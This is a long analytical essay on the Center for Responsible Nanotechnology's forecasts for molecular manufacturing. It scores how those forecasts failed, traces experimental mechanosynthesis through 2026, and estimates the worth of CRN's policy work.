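CRN's sixth founding position, written early in 2003, kept only the earliest of Phoenix's three dates, saying that nanofactories might arrive within a decade. That summer, Phoenix wrote in the journal of the Federation of American Scientists (2003) that he had "very little doubt" that somebody would develop molecular manufacturing within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. In November, Rawstern introduced his interview with Phoenix by saying that a nanofactory seemed likely within the lifetimes of people then in their fifties, which would mean roughly 2025 to 2035.

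In February 2004 Phoenix reported from a Miami conference organized by the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers (Nanotechnology Now, *February 2004 Nanotechnology News*). In *Running Out of Time*, he wrote that there was "no doubt in my mind" that diamondoid manufacturing was possible in five years, and that it might take three with real effort.

Phoenix's evidence came mostly from conversations. He asked a researcher whether he could remake a tiny silicon machine in a light-hardened polymer, and the researcher said "Sure." When Phoenix asked him to design a scanning probe microscope with four degrees of freedom, the man was not certain he could, but Phoenix counted this as progress because the question would have been unthinkable a year or two earlier. Some students had built a good methanol fuel cell for fun. Another group could squeeze light into a trench 50 nanometres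 wide, which Phoenix admitted had little to do with molecular manufacturing. He took all this to show that the basic techniques were mature enough for ordinary graduate students to combine. That may have been true of lithography and fuel cells, but nobody in his account had made a molecular machine capable of building things.

Within weeks Treder wrote that molecular manufacturing would almost certainly arrive within twenty years, "and perhaps much sooner". This is consistent with Phoenix's five years, which was an estimate of how soon people could develop it if they tried, whereas Treder was predicting when it would arrive. But a reader who saw both would probably remember the five years. In January 2005 *A Time to Prepare* (Treder 2005) said that molecular manufacturing was possible by 2010, likely by 2015 and almost certain by 2020, and CRN used these dates for at least the next two years.

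| When | Who | Possible by | Likely by | Almost certain by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Phoenix | 2012 | 2017 | 2032 |
| Early 2003 | CRN's founding positions | 2013 | | |
| Summer 2003 | Phoenix | 2013 | | 2033 |
| November 2003 | Introduction to Rawstern's interview | | About 2025–2035 | |
| February 2004 | Phoenix | 2009, or 2007 with real effort | | |
| March 2004 | Treder | "Perhaps much sooner" | | 2024 |
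| January 2005 | Treder | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
| November 2006 | Treder | | 2015 | 2020 |
| April 2007 | Treder | | 2015 | 2020 |
| December 2007 | CRN press release | 2020, according to "some experts" | | |
| February 2008 | Treder | 2010–2015 | 2015–2020 | 2020–2025 |

Between July 2002 and January 2005, CRN moved its "almost certain" date from 2032 to 2020. The years 2020, 2024 and 2025 have passed without a nanofactory, while 2032 is still in the future.

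Part of the change may come from a difference between two people, since Phoenix, the engineer, gave the thirty-year figures and Treder gave the shorter ones. Perhaps neither changed his mind very much. But Treder wrote on behalf of CRN, and Phoenix, its director of research, had himself moved towards earlier dates by the time he got to Miami.

The experiments with single silicon atoms and folded DNA also provided some new evidence for an earlier date. CRN's wider definition of molecular manufacturing was another fair reason to expect one. Phoenix's nanofactory design didn't justify an earlier date, because it started from the assumption that the first fabricator already existed.

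Political developments, however, weakened the case for the forecast. Phoenix had written in 2002 that the work might take years or decades longer if the wrong people came to believe that assemblers were impossible. Since then Smalley had argued in a leading chemistry magazine that they were, and Congress had dropped the proposed feasibility study from the 2003 nanotechnology act. No government had announced a crash programme. CRN could not rule out a secret one, which Phoenix thought would be hard to detect, but that possibility did not justify near certainty. On Phoenix's own account of what mattered most, CRN should have moved the dates later.

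In January 2005, Treder attached a different condition to his dates, "assuming the theory works", and called the technology apparently inevitable if it did. He no longer raised the question of who would pay. In *Predicting the Future*, in November 2006, Treder (2006) repeated 2015 and 2020 without even that condition, saying that CRN had solid grounds for them. He also wrote that CRN did not claim to predict the future, and that predictions deserve less trust the further ahead they look.

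### Scoring "almost certainly"

Treder liked the novelist David Brin's idea of a public registry of predictions. Such a registry is much more useful if the predictions have numerical probabilities, but CRN used words. "Might by 2010" is hardly a forecast, because no outcome could prove it wrong. "Almost certainly by 2020" is much better, and readers can score it once they assign a probability to "almost certainly". In 1964 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, proposed that "almost certain" should mean about 93 per cent.

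The usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25. No nanofactory existed by the end of 2020, so o is 0 and CRN's score is 0.93² = 0.86. A sceptic who had given the same event a 5 per cent chance would have scored 0.0025.

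One missed forecast cannot show that someone is a bad forecaster, since events with a 93 per cent chance should fail to happen about one time in fourteen. The 2015 and 2020 forecasts concern the same event, so they do not count as two mistakes. Still, the outcome favours a sceptic who put the chance at 5 per cent, because it was nearly fourteen times as likely on that estimate (95 per cent) as on CRN's (7 per cent).

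Treder's condition that the theory works would have given CRN only a weak defence of its forecast. The forecast was wrong if the theory does work, and if it doesn't, neither the forecast nor CRN's warnings about an arms race still apply.

### Why an early date mattered to CRN

Treder thought that CRN's other positions would seem academic without urgency. Such a group has a reason to prefer early dates, even if everyone in it is honest. Its work becomes more important as the date gets closer, and a thirty-year delay would leave it with little to do. In CRN's launch press release (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology 2003), Phoenix said, "The more we investigate, however, the more urgency we see."

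In March 2004 Treder asked whether CRN should be a dispassionate observer or a concerned activist, and answered that it wanted to stand in between, as "informed, principled, interested analysts and, ultimately, effective advocates". He named free exchange of information, constructive dialogue with critics and a willingness to be wrong as three principles for checking CRN's views. He noted that disagreement from many learned people did not prove CRN wrong but was a reason to look for errors. Phoenix had complained to him that audiences kept hearing CRN's moderate proposals as extreme.

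The middle position between analyst and advocate is hard to hold on dates, because an analyst wants the most likely date and an advocate wants the earliest defensible one. Treder also wrote that the main motivation for CRN's work was the conclusion that the technology would almost certainly arrive within twenty years. The date was therefore both a finding of CRN's research and the reason for doing it, so CRN would have had to be willing to close in order to accept that the date was wrong.

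A more innocent explanation for at least some of the optimism is that people who expect a technology soon are the ones who start organizations to prepare for it. That would explain why the dates were early, but not why they moved twelve years earlier after CRN's founders had begun thinking about the subject. Nothing suggests that Treder or Phoenix gave dates they did not believe. They were unpaid, they published their reasoning, and in 2008 Treder printed the old dates next to the new ones.

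CRN also probably did not need the earlier dates. Treder had said in 2003 that creating an international body to control the technology might take as long as twenty years. If so, Phoenix's original forecast, which put the technology's likely arrival fifteen years away, was already a good argument for starting at once.

### The task force and its essays

In August 2005 CRN assembled a task force to study the consequences of molecular manufacturing. *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), lists among the task force's members the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, David Brin, and Jerry Glenn of the United Nations University's Millennium Project. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the Society of Police Futurists International also took part. Treder said that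 technical progress was faster than when CRN was founded, and cited a new project by the Foresight Institute and the research organization Battelle to write a "roadmap" for the technology. The roadmap had yet to be written, so the project was evidence of growing interest more than of technical progress.

The task force was supposed to begin by establishing a factual foundation, then identify problems and recommend solutions. By early 2006 it had more than 60 members, according to Cascio, and its first project was a set of essays on their greatest concerns. The journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published 22 of them in March and May 2006. Kurzweil wrote on dangers and defences, and Robert Freitas asked whether molecular manufacturing was too dangerous to allow. ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology Expert Analysis* (2006), which carries CRN's announcement of the second batch, describes essays on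 subjects from commerce and criminology to ethics and the distant future.

Asking people what worries them most about a technology is a sensible way to collect risks, but it assumes the technology will arrive. The project's members included strong believers in the technology, and Kurzweil and Freitas had worked on such forecasts for years. The project did not prompt them to question whether 2015 was a reasonable date.

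### Eight scenarios, one of them a delay

In 2007 CRN tried a different method, scenario planning. More than 50 people from six continents met by telephone conference and internet chat, worked on shared documents, and wrote eight stories about how molecular manufacturing might arrive. Nanowerk, which published the stories that December, lists among their subjects a secret American military programme, a boom in home-built fabricating machines, a presidential commission investigating a crisis, a dispute over Singapore's water supply and a climate that warms much faster than scientists expected. An organization using this method tests its policies against all the stories, without having to believe any of them, and prefers policies that work reasonably well in most.

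The introduction to CRN's *Nano Tomorrows* states the one rule for its writers, that nanofactories should arrive no later than 2022. It calls the technology a "critical uncertainty", but the uncertainty it describes is how the technology would emerge. A government comparing the eight stories could therefore learn whether an inspection scheme would survive both a war and a pandemic, but not whether the scheme would be worth funding if the factories were fifty years away.

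In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenario *A Goal Postponed*, each partial success draws people away from the original aim. The company Zyvex makes atomically exact patterns on silicon in 2011, and others turn them into sensors and fast circuits. DNA structures grow from one micrometre to a hundred. Officials at the National Nanotechnology Initiative start calling this work "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing", and science writers follow them. The Nanofactory Collaboration, Freitas and Merkle's group, makes progress with diamond but cannot get funding. Each delay makes funders less interested, and the lack of money causes the next delay. The Collaboration keeps promising a nanofactory in five years for a few million dollars.

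The economics in the story make the funders' attitude believable. By 2022, ordinary methods can make a milligram of precise structure for $1,000, or $1 billion a kilogram. The Collaboration promises $100 a kilogram, ten million times cheaper. But the ordinary methods have been getting four times cheaper every year, and at that rate they would reach $100 a kilogram in about twelve years without a nanofactory, so a funder could reasonably wait.

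The story ends in 2022 with a complete blueprint and a promise of real molecular manufacturing in "just a few more years", so it breaks the project's only rule. Most people in the story respond, "We've heard it all before, and we'll believe it when we see it."

*A Goal Postponed* is the closest CRN came to imagining its own failure, but it blames the delay on money and attention. In the story, the chemistry works, but slowly, and the microscopes become precise enough. Jones and Moriarty had expected trouble from unstable surfaces, friction and reactions that would not carry over from one material to another, but none of these stops the Collaboration.

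### The revised dates and the claim of convergence

CRN was already less confident when it released the scenarios. ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution* reproduces the announcement, in which Treder called a fifteen-year timetable, which would end in 2022, "arguably optimistic", though "by no means outrageous". Eight months earlier he had considered the technology almost certain by 2020, but the announcement gave 2020 as the early end of the range, the date by which "some experts" thought it might be possible. It listed four encouraging events: the National Research Council's review, a call for research proposals from DARPA (the US military's research agency), some British grants, and the finished roadmap.

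In February 2008 Treder announced that CRN now thought molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010 to 2015, would "more plausibly" arrive by 2015 to 2020, and would almost certainly arrive by 2020 to 2025. Each old date had become the start of a five-year range, so the forecast had moved back by up to five years. CRN had also replaced "likely" with the weaker "more plausibly". Treder gave no reason for the revision.

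In January 2005, CRN's "likely" and "almost certain" dates for the nanofactory were ten and fifteen years away. In February 2008, measured to the middle of the new ranges, they were still about ten and fifteen years away.

Treder took a more cheerful view, writing that the scientific mainstream had moved its estimate from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050 at the earliest, and now to "perhaps around 2030 or so". Since CRN's own dates had moved later, he thought the two were converging and that this was removing uncertainty.

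He named no scientist or institution for any of these mainstream dates. The National Research Council, whose review CRN often cited in support, had declined to give a date and had said that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve. Some of the narrowing also came from CRN moving its own dates later, which did not count in its favour. Two forecasts can move closer together and both be wrong. Even if the mainstream had settled on 2030, CRN's dates would have been at least a decade too early by that estimate.

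The forecasts that did resemble CRN's were often about technologies other than molecular manufacturing. CRN's *The Meaning of Nanotechnology* reproduced a timeline by Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation. In it, systems of thousands of interacting nanoscale parts would begin to appear around 2010, and systems resembling a living cell a few years later. CRN assumed that these systems would include molecular manufacturing. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* expected "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020, meaning networks of molecules and larger molecular structures. Such a network might work well as a drug or sensor, but it would not be a factory that could build more factories.

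Press coverage was even weaker evidence. In *Mild, Wild, and Magical*, Treder (2007) quoted an article that put assemblers "10 years or more down the road", and thought this fitted CRN's dates neatly. Ten years from 2007 is 2017, two years after CRN's "likely" date, and "or more" could mean any length of time. The same article cited a congressional study's forecast that tiny robots would be repairing DNA inside the human body by 2015 to 2020. The article conceded that this sounded outrageous, but Treder took the coverage as a sign that the mainstream was coming round.

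### How CRN stopped

Treder ended his 2008 review by saying that CRN should step back and decide what it wanted to achieve in the next five years, but CRN did not last that long. The IEET, which had announced the task force, needed a full-time managing director, and Treder had been involved with it since its founding. Hughes (2011), in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, recalled that a promotion at Trinity College had left him less time to run the IEET, and that he persuaded Treder to take over. Treder stepped down in December 2011 after three years in the post, so he must have started around the end of 2008.

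CRN did not stay active for long after Treder left. It had never had paid positions, and he had been its president or executive director throughout. The copyright notice on a surviving copy of its website runs from 2002 to 2008, and the line about its parent charity is in the past tense ("CRN was an affiliate of World Care").

At the IEET, Treder edited other people's essays on emerging technologies and recruited dozens of contributors. Bostrom, who had served on the task force while chairing the IEET's board, gave up the chair in the same month that Treder left. Hughes wrote that Bostrom was busy running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and working on a study of superintelligence and its catastrophic risks. Phoenix was still thinking about molecular manufacturing when GiveWell interviewed him in 2014.

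## Molecular manufacturing after 2008, and why the dates failed

While CRN was winding down, laboratories were beginning to test the chemistry that it had assumed would work in its forecasts. A roadmap, a US military programme and a British experiment date from 2007 to 2009, but none led to a fabricator. The clearest success, a tool that adds carbon to a silicon surface two atoms at a time, came only in 2026. CRN had thought a nanofactory almost certain by 2020.

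### The roadmap and the DARPA contracts

Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) was the most ambitious attempt to plan the work. It took three years and more than 70 contributors, according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008). Battelle helps to run several US national laboratories, three of which hosted the workshops. Drexler led the technical work with Alex Kawczak of Battelle and John Randall of Zyvex Labs, a Texas company. Freitas and Jones took part. In *Nanotechnology roadmap published*, Drexler (2007) called it the first broad effort to work out how existing laboratory techniques could lead, step by step, to more advanced ones. The official version followed on 29 January 2008, according to Peterson's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (2008).

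The roadmap's recommendations show how much was missing. It called for stable, reproducible microscope tips, tips that could pick up and release a known building block, and positioning accurate to better than 0.1 nanometres. It also called for design software and a way to combine large DNA frameworks with engineered proteins. CRN welcomed the roadmap as a good sign, yet in 2007 it still thought a nanofactory possible by 2010, only three years after a panel of specialists had listed a dependable tip as something still to be invented.

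The roadmap also sensibly noted that industry can seldom afford long, risky research, and that any such path needed "intermediate milestones that demonstrate real benefits". The best early products would be those valuable in tiny quantities, such as sensors, catalysts and drugs.

DARPA's programme had a narrower purpose. Kenny explained in *The Tip-Based Nanofabrication Program* that existing methods made large quantities of either disordered or identical structures. DARPA wanted what he called "controlled diversity", so that engineers could build devices and systems. According to Zyvex Labs' *APMC Approach to Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)*, the agency also gave Zyvex two contracts, one to study the feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing and one to develop it.

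Zyvex's method starts with a silicon surface covered by a single layer of hydrogen. Electrons from the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. The bare spots react readily, so metals, oxides or other materials stick only there. Randall (2009) reported that the tip could remove single atoms. Zyvex planned to grow silicon on the bare spots, layer by layer, but Randall listed large problems with preparing samples, making tips, placing patterns and working fast enough.

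Speed was still a problem nine years later. Instruments that write one spot at a time roughly follow Tennant's law, under which the area written per hour is proportional to the fifth power of the smallest feature's size, so halving the feature size makes the same area take 32 times as long to write. In *Highly parallel scanning tunneling microscope based hydrogen depassivation lithography*, Randall, Owen and colleagues (2018) proposed about 7 million independently controlled tips on a 300-millimetre wafer, but acknowledged that even this would not make the method competitive for consumer chips. Zyvex now sells a control system for this kind of lithography, which draws patterns on silicon but does not build machines.

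### Carbon on diamond

The British experiment was designed to test the chemistry directly. In April 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a three-year computational study of the smallest set of tools that could build diamond, including the reactions needed to make and recharge the tools themselves. Moriarty, who had been arguing with Freitas since 2005, decided to test it. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he had won a five-year grant of £1.53 million, then about $3 million, starting that October. He would have one postdoctoral researcher, four doctoral students and new low-temperature equipment for this work alone. This was roughly the kind of preliminary study Jones had said he would fund.

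The diamond work lasted about ten months. Moriarty's group got a few poorly resolved images of the diamond surface but never got as far as placing an atom on it. He later explained that the trouble was mostly practical. A tip often loses its sharp end, and on silicon an experimenter can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Silicon is also easy to clean, by heating it to about 1,200 °C with an electric current and letting it cool, whereas preparing a good diamond surface takes a lot of work.

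The group moved to silicon, where it did much better. One result was a tiny switch, in which the tip flips a pair of silicon atoms between two positions by force alone. But the theoretical study was about diamond, and nobody had tested its predictions.

The calculations were less settled than they looked. To place a pair of carbon atoms, a tool must leave the pair behind when it pulls away. In a 2004 simulation by Freitas, Merkle and others, a germanium-tipped tool failed to do this in four attempts out of five. In a later simulation it succeeded every time, and only an experiment could show which result was right.

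The Collaboration had hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. Its website now describes its goal in the past tense and dates the first full account of how to develop a nanofactory to 2025. That account, in *Nanofactory Roadmap* (listed in Freitas and Merkle 2006), is dated 2008/2025.

### Carbon on silicon

Freitas and Merkle had meanwhile found a backer in the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints money and passports. According to the biography of the chemist Damian Allis in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Allis joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company acquired it in 2017. The firm became CBN Nano Technologies. In July 2019 the Canadian government put C$40 million into its C$220 million project, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*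 (2019). Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project would take five years. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* explained that the company wanted features that forgers could not copy, such as microscopic material that only a special scanner could find.

CBN's scientists inverted the scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one has a sharp metal tip, whose exact arrangement of atoms is hard to know and may change during the work. In CBN's version, the moving part carries the workpiece, a small, flat face of crystalline silicon. Tall molecules stand on a second piece of silicon below it, and each one acts as a tip. The same molecule first images the flat face and then reacts with it. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically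 Precise Fabrication* (2026) shows the arrangement used in the first experiment, which pulled single hydrogen atoms off the silicon. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that this worked in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026 came the step that Moriarty had not been able to attempt. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a molecule with three legs and a cage like a tiny piece of diamond, with a germanium atom at one corner. The germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair until it is needed. The procedure, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, went like this:

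1. Remove two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the silicon face with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive sites.
2. Take the molecule away from the site and strip off its iodine cap with a higher voltage.
3. Line the molecule up with the two sites and turn the voltage off.
4. Bring the silicon closer and pull it back, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking an image after each try, until the image changes.

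The carbon pair bonds to the silicon, and when the tool pulls back, either that bond or the carbon's bond to germanium has to break. The calculated strengths were almost equal, but the germanium bond was very slightly stronger, which would have left the carbon on the tool. In the experiment, the germanium bond broke in nearly every case.

The team placed single pairs successfully in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). It arranged nine pairs, 18 carbon atoms in all, in the shape of an X. It also added a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four successful transfers, with measured yields of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so about 70 per cent of attempts would succeed.

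In June, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries, or 54 per cent, on silicon without the hydrogen. Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the tool's germanium with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature much easier to maintain than a lower one. The team used it to take out about ten atoms in sequence, and sometimes to remove a stray atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

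These results settle part of the old argument. Smalley had said that an atom stuck to a tool might not come off in the right place, but on these surfaces it usually comes off where it should. Biostasis, a cryonics website whose readers hope that molecular machines will repair frozen bodies, has an interest in the matter, but it is right that the "sticky finger" problem was one of tool design in this case. Smalley's claim that only a few reactions would work is still open. So far, the reactions that work are removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms.

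### DNA, proteins and AI

The easier route that Phoenix recommended, using molecules that fold themselves, has produced far more. In DNA origami, short strands hold one long strand in a chosen shape, and laboratories now make such structures routinely. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes a review of the field that covers moving structures, sensors, drug delivery and electronics. The review also finds that problems with stability, scale, safety and manufacturing still limit practical use.

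Protein design has changed even more. Drexler expected biochemists to learn to design new proteins, and they have. In 2024 David Baker won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, alongside two Google DeepMind researchers whose AI system predicts how proteins fold. Baker's laboratory has designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a ring, much as Drexler imagined in 1986, but the ring turns by random motion, with nothing driving it in one direction.

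Nobody has made a folded machine that builds other machines by putting parts where a programme directs. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) acknowledged that Drexler's original proposal "remains unrealized several decades later". It also explained that self-assembly alone is not enough, because the attractions between the blocks must encode the finished shape. Bigger structures therefore need increasingly elaborate blocks and some way to correct errors.

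Most of the designs at Foresight's workshop therefore combined the two methods. In one design, a solution of blocks a few nanometres across flows past a probe, and one block attaches to the probe through an adapter. The probe holds the block against the growing structure until it bonds, then pulls away, and a voltage frees the probe from the used adapter. Blocks of this size tolerate thermal motion, so assembly could take place at room temperature. In a 2005 proposal to NASA, Phoenix had described a very similar method. Eighteen years later, the method was still a proposal, and the report listed as an open question whether such methods could make working machines or only static structures.

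AI has begun to take over some of the laboratory work as well. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves single molecules to build materials. According to Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, it worked for more than 25 hours to make a structure with electronic properties that the researchers had chosen beforehand. A machine that does not get tired is an advantage, since finding a good tip and checking each step take up most of an experimenter's day. But the system still handles only one molecule at a time. AI has improved the prospects for protein machines more than for diamond ones, because designers can learn from a vast record of natural proteins, and there is no such record of reactions on diamond.

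### What a self-copying factory would still need

The table sets Phoenix's assumptions beside the best mechanosynthesis results to late 2026.

| | What CRN's designs assumed | CBN's results, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Between one in a billion and one in a trillion | About one in 15 when placing carbon, none in 163 removals of silicon |
| Size of product | 1.4 billion atoms in one nanoblock | 18 carbon atoms in one pattern |
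| Speed | 130,000 atoms a second per fabricator | Two atoms per transfer, with repeated imaging |
| Tools | The machine recharges its own | Each molecule gives up its carbon once |
| Self-copying | A duplicate factory in about 15 hours | No part of the apparatus |

The perfect score of 163 is only limited evidence of reliability. A tool that failed once in 60 tries on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through 163 trials without a failure. Showing by trial alone that an error rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a failure.

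Speed is a worse problem. Even at a generous two atoms per transfer and one transfer a minute, building the half-billion-atom fabricator that Phoenix had in mind would take about 475 years. Adding tips would not by itself shorten that time. Randall's proposed tips would stand about a tenth of a millimetre apart, some 500 times the width of a fabricator, so each would be working on a separate machine. For several tips to share the work, they would have to make separate parts that were then joined, and nobody has shown how to do that at this scale either.

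### Later estimates

Later forecasters mostly gave much longer times than CRN. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something like a nanofactory was 100 to 300 years away. In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 1 to 2 per cent if transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) did not come first. He put the chance that the technology was possible at all at 20 to 70 per cent, and if it was, his median date was about 2110. He stressed that all these numbers were rough guesses.

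Snodin calculated the AI case separately. He took a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is feasible, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then deliver it before 2040:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03

That brought his total to 4 or 5 per cent. The total depends heavily on the first number, the probability of transformative AI by 2040. Raising that to 50 per cent gives a total of 10 per cent, or more if the AI arrives early enough to leave many years for the work. The last number is the hardest to defend, because AI can think of experiments much faster than anyone can cool a microscope, prepare a surface and carry them out.

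The CBN results are some reason to raise the other figure, the 1 to 2 per cent chance without AI. Snodin had considered microscopes the less promising route, but thought that if his forecast proved too cautious, unexpectedly fast progress with them might be the most likely reason. But the results cover only the first of a very long series of steps, and doubling the figure would still leave it below 5 per cent.

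More recent forecasts with shorter dates are usually not about molecular manufacturing. In August 2026 the physicist Song Fengqi of Nanjing University said that atomic-scale manufacturing might see a wave of industrial development within ten years (高雅丽, 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). He meant materials one atom thick, gentler ways of processing chips and new artificial molecules. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), an admiring look back at Drexler's book, still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

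### Why the dates failed

CRN's defenders can point out that Phoenix's shortest forecast was conditional on a large government programme. No government started one, so the forecast has never been tested directly.

His forecast for a private company has come closer. In 2002 Phoenix supposed that a company would start work after about fifteen years, with a good chance of building an assembler for $100 million. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, fifteen years later. Its project had a budget of about US$170 million, more than Phoenix's figure even after inflation, and the two leading designers of diamond tools were on the team. Phoenix was accurate about the business but badly wrong about the chemistry, since nine years after the purchase the company had placed only 18 carbon atoms in a pattern.

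This is a single case, and the company may have started before the tools were ready. CBN also wanted security features for banknotes and may not have been trying to build an assembler as fast as possible. Still, it is the best available evidence on whether money was all that was missing, and it suggests that the first step was much harder than CRN supposed. In his 2003 nanofactory design, Phoenix had assumed that this step was already done.

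Funding for other kinds of nanoscience explains less. With support from the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, somebody might have tried to put carbon on diamond five years before Moriarty did, but they would have faced the same hard surface and blunt tips with older equipment. Some of the money for other nanoscience also paid for better microscopes and DNA structures, which any route to a nanofactory would need.

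The lack of a product to sell along the way probably mattered more. Chipmakers could pay for each generation of smaller transistors with profits from the last, and even a slightly smaller transistor was worth having. Eighteen carbon atoms on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero have no commercial value. The products that did emerge drew researchers away from molecular manufacturing. People who fold DNA can make drug carriers and sensors, so they have little reason to spend a decade on a machine that builds machines. The roadmap had warned of this in 2007, and CRN's own scenario *A Goal Postponed* described it well. These incentives explain why so few people worked on the problem, but the few who did were also stuck on the chemistry.

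CRN probably expected success because it mistook better tools for progress towards the goal. Microscopes had improved, students could build fuel cells, and researchers had folded DNA into octahedrons. These were fair signs that nanoscience was advancing, but physicists had been moving single atoms since 1989 and nobody had yet used one of these tools to make another. A better guide would have been the number of different reactions that a microscope tip could carry out reliably, or the longest sequence of reactions it could complete without a mistake. In 2005 both were close to zero, and neither had a trend from which to forecast a date.

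Advocates of molecular manufacturing conclude instead that people neglected the idea without ever refuting it. Few people ever worked on the research problems that Freitas and Merkle had listed. Until 2017 the main experiment aimed directly at diamond was Moriarty's, which cost less than one large laboratory might spend in a year. Snodin guessed in 2022 that well-directed work received only $10 million to $100 million a year worldwide, most of it at Zyvex and CBN. When substantial funding did arrive, it led to results that many chemists had thought unlikely, and no experiment since has shown that a law of nature rules out molecular manufacturing.

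The advocates are right about the neglect, and the CBN experiments are the best support they have had. But scientists had a reason to stay away. There was hardly a specific proposal to test until Freitas and Merkle published their set of tools in 2008, and the first serious test stopped before it reached the chemistry. The neglect does not excuse the failed forecasts either. Phoenix and Treder had complained about it since 2003, so they knew hardly anyone was working on a nanofactory when they called one almost certain by 2020.

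## Whether CRN's policy work had value without the technology

CRN's predicted dates for molecular manufacturing were wrong, but that does not settle whether its policy work was a sensible use of time in 2003, whether the work changed anything, or whether it would help if somebody later built a nanofactory.

### What two volunteers had to achieve to break even

In 2003 nobody had shown that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Smalley had said it was, but his main argument was weak. Guesses about when it would arrive ranged from ten to forty years. One could reasonably have given nanofactories a small chance of arriving within a generation, but not the near certainty that CRN soon claimed.

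A rough calculation shows how much work such a small chance could justify. All the numbers in it are invented. Treder and Phoenix worked unpaid for about six years, which makes twelve person-years at most. At $80,000 a year, their labour was worth about $1 million. Suppose that a nanofactory arms race would end in a war that killed 10 million people, roughly the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. Suppose also that a good malaria charity could have saved 200 lives with the same $1 million, at $5,000 each. CRN breaks even if its chance P of preventing the war satisfies

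P × 10,000,000 = 200

so P has to be one in 50,000.

That looks like a low bar, but P combines three chances:

P = a × w × e

Here a is the chance that nanofactories arrive, w is the chance that they lead to such a war if nobody prepares, and e is the chance that CRN's work prevents it. The table gives the value of e at which CRN breaks even when w is 10 per cent.

| Chance that nanofactories arrive | Chance CRN needed of preventing the war |
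|---|---|
| 93 per cent ("almost certain") | 1 in 4,650 |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 250 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 50 |

The founders could easily have believed they had a one in 4,650 chance of making the difference. One in 250 is a lot to expect of two volunteers with no official position, and one in 50 is implausible. CRN's early dates therefore made the work look considerably more worthwhile to the people doing it.

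Small groups of people have sometimes changed arms policy. *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* (Ibrügger, 2005), a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, credits American biologists, particularly Matthew Meselson, with persuading the Nixon administration that biological weapons endangered the United States. Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international convention followed in 1972. But Meselson was arguing about weapons the government already had, whereas CRN had to persuade officials that molecular manufacturing was possible.

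### Two objections to the calculation

The answer depends heavily on how bad the imagined war is. If it would kill everybody alive in 2003, the break-even value of P falls from one in 50,000 to about one in 30 million, and almost any project with some connection to the subject would pass. *Molecular Manufacturing: Social and Ethical Considerations*, an article in a Dartmouth undergraduate science journal, describes the extreme case. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any action with the slightest chance of causing it is forbidden. The article's example is the atomic bomb, which nobody could have tested on this reasoning because some physicists thought it had a remote chance of igniting the atmosphere.

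Assuming an infinite loss also doesn't help a group like CRN decide what to do, because its own work might have made a war more likely. An official who read CRN's warning about a sole owner of the technology might have seen it as a reason to seek a treaty or to develop the technology first. If the chance of provoking a race was as large as the chance of preventing one, the expected benefit was zero, however terrible the war. Nobody can estimate chances of one in several thousand well enough to know which was larger. This is a better reason for doubt than the size of the numbers, and CRN's essays hardly discussed it.

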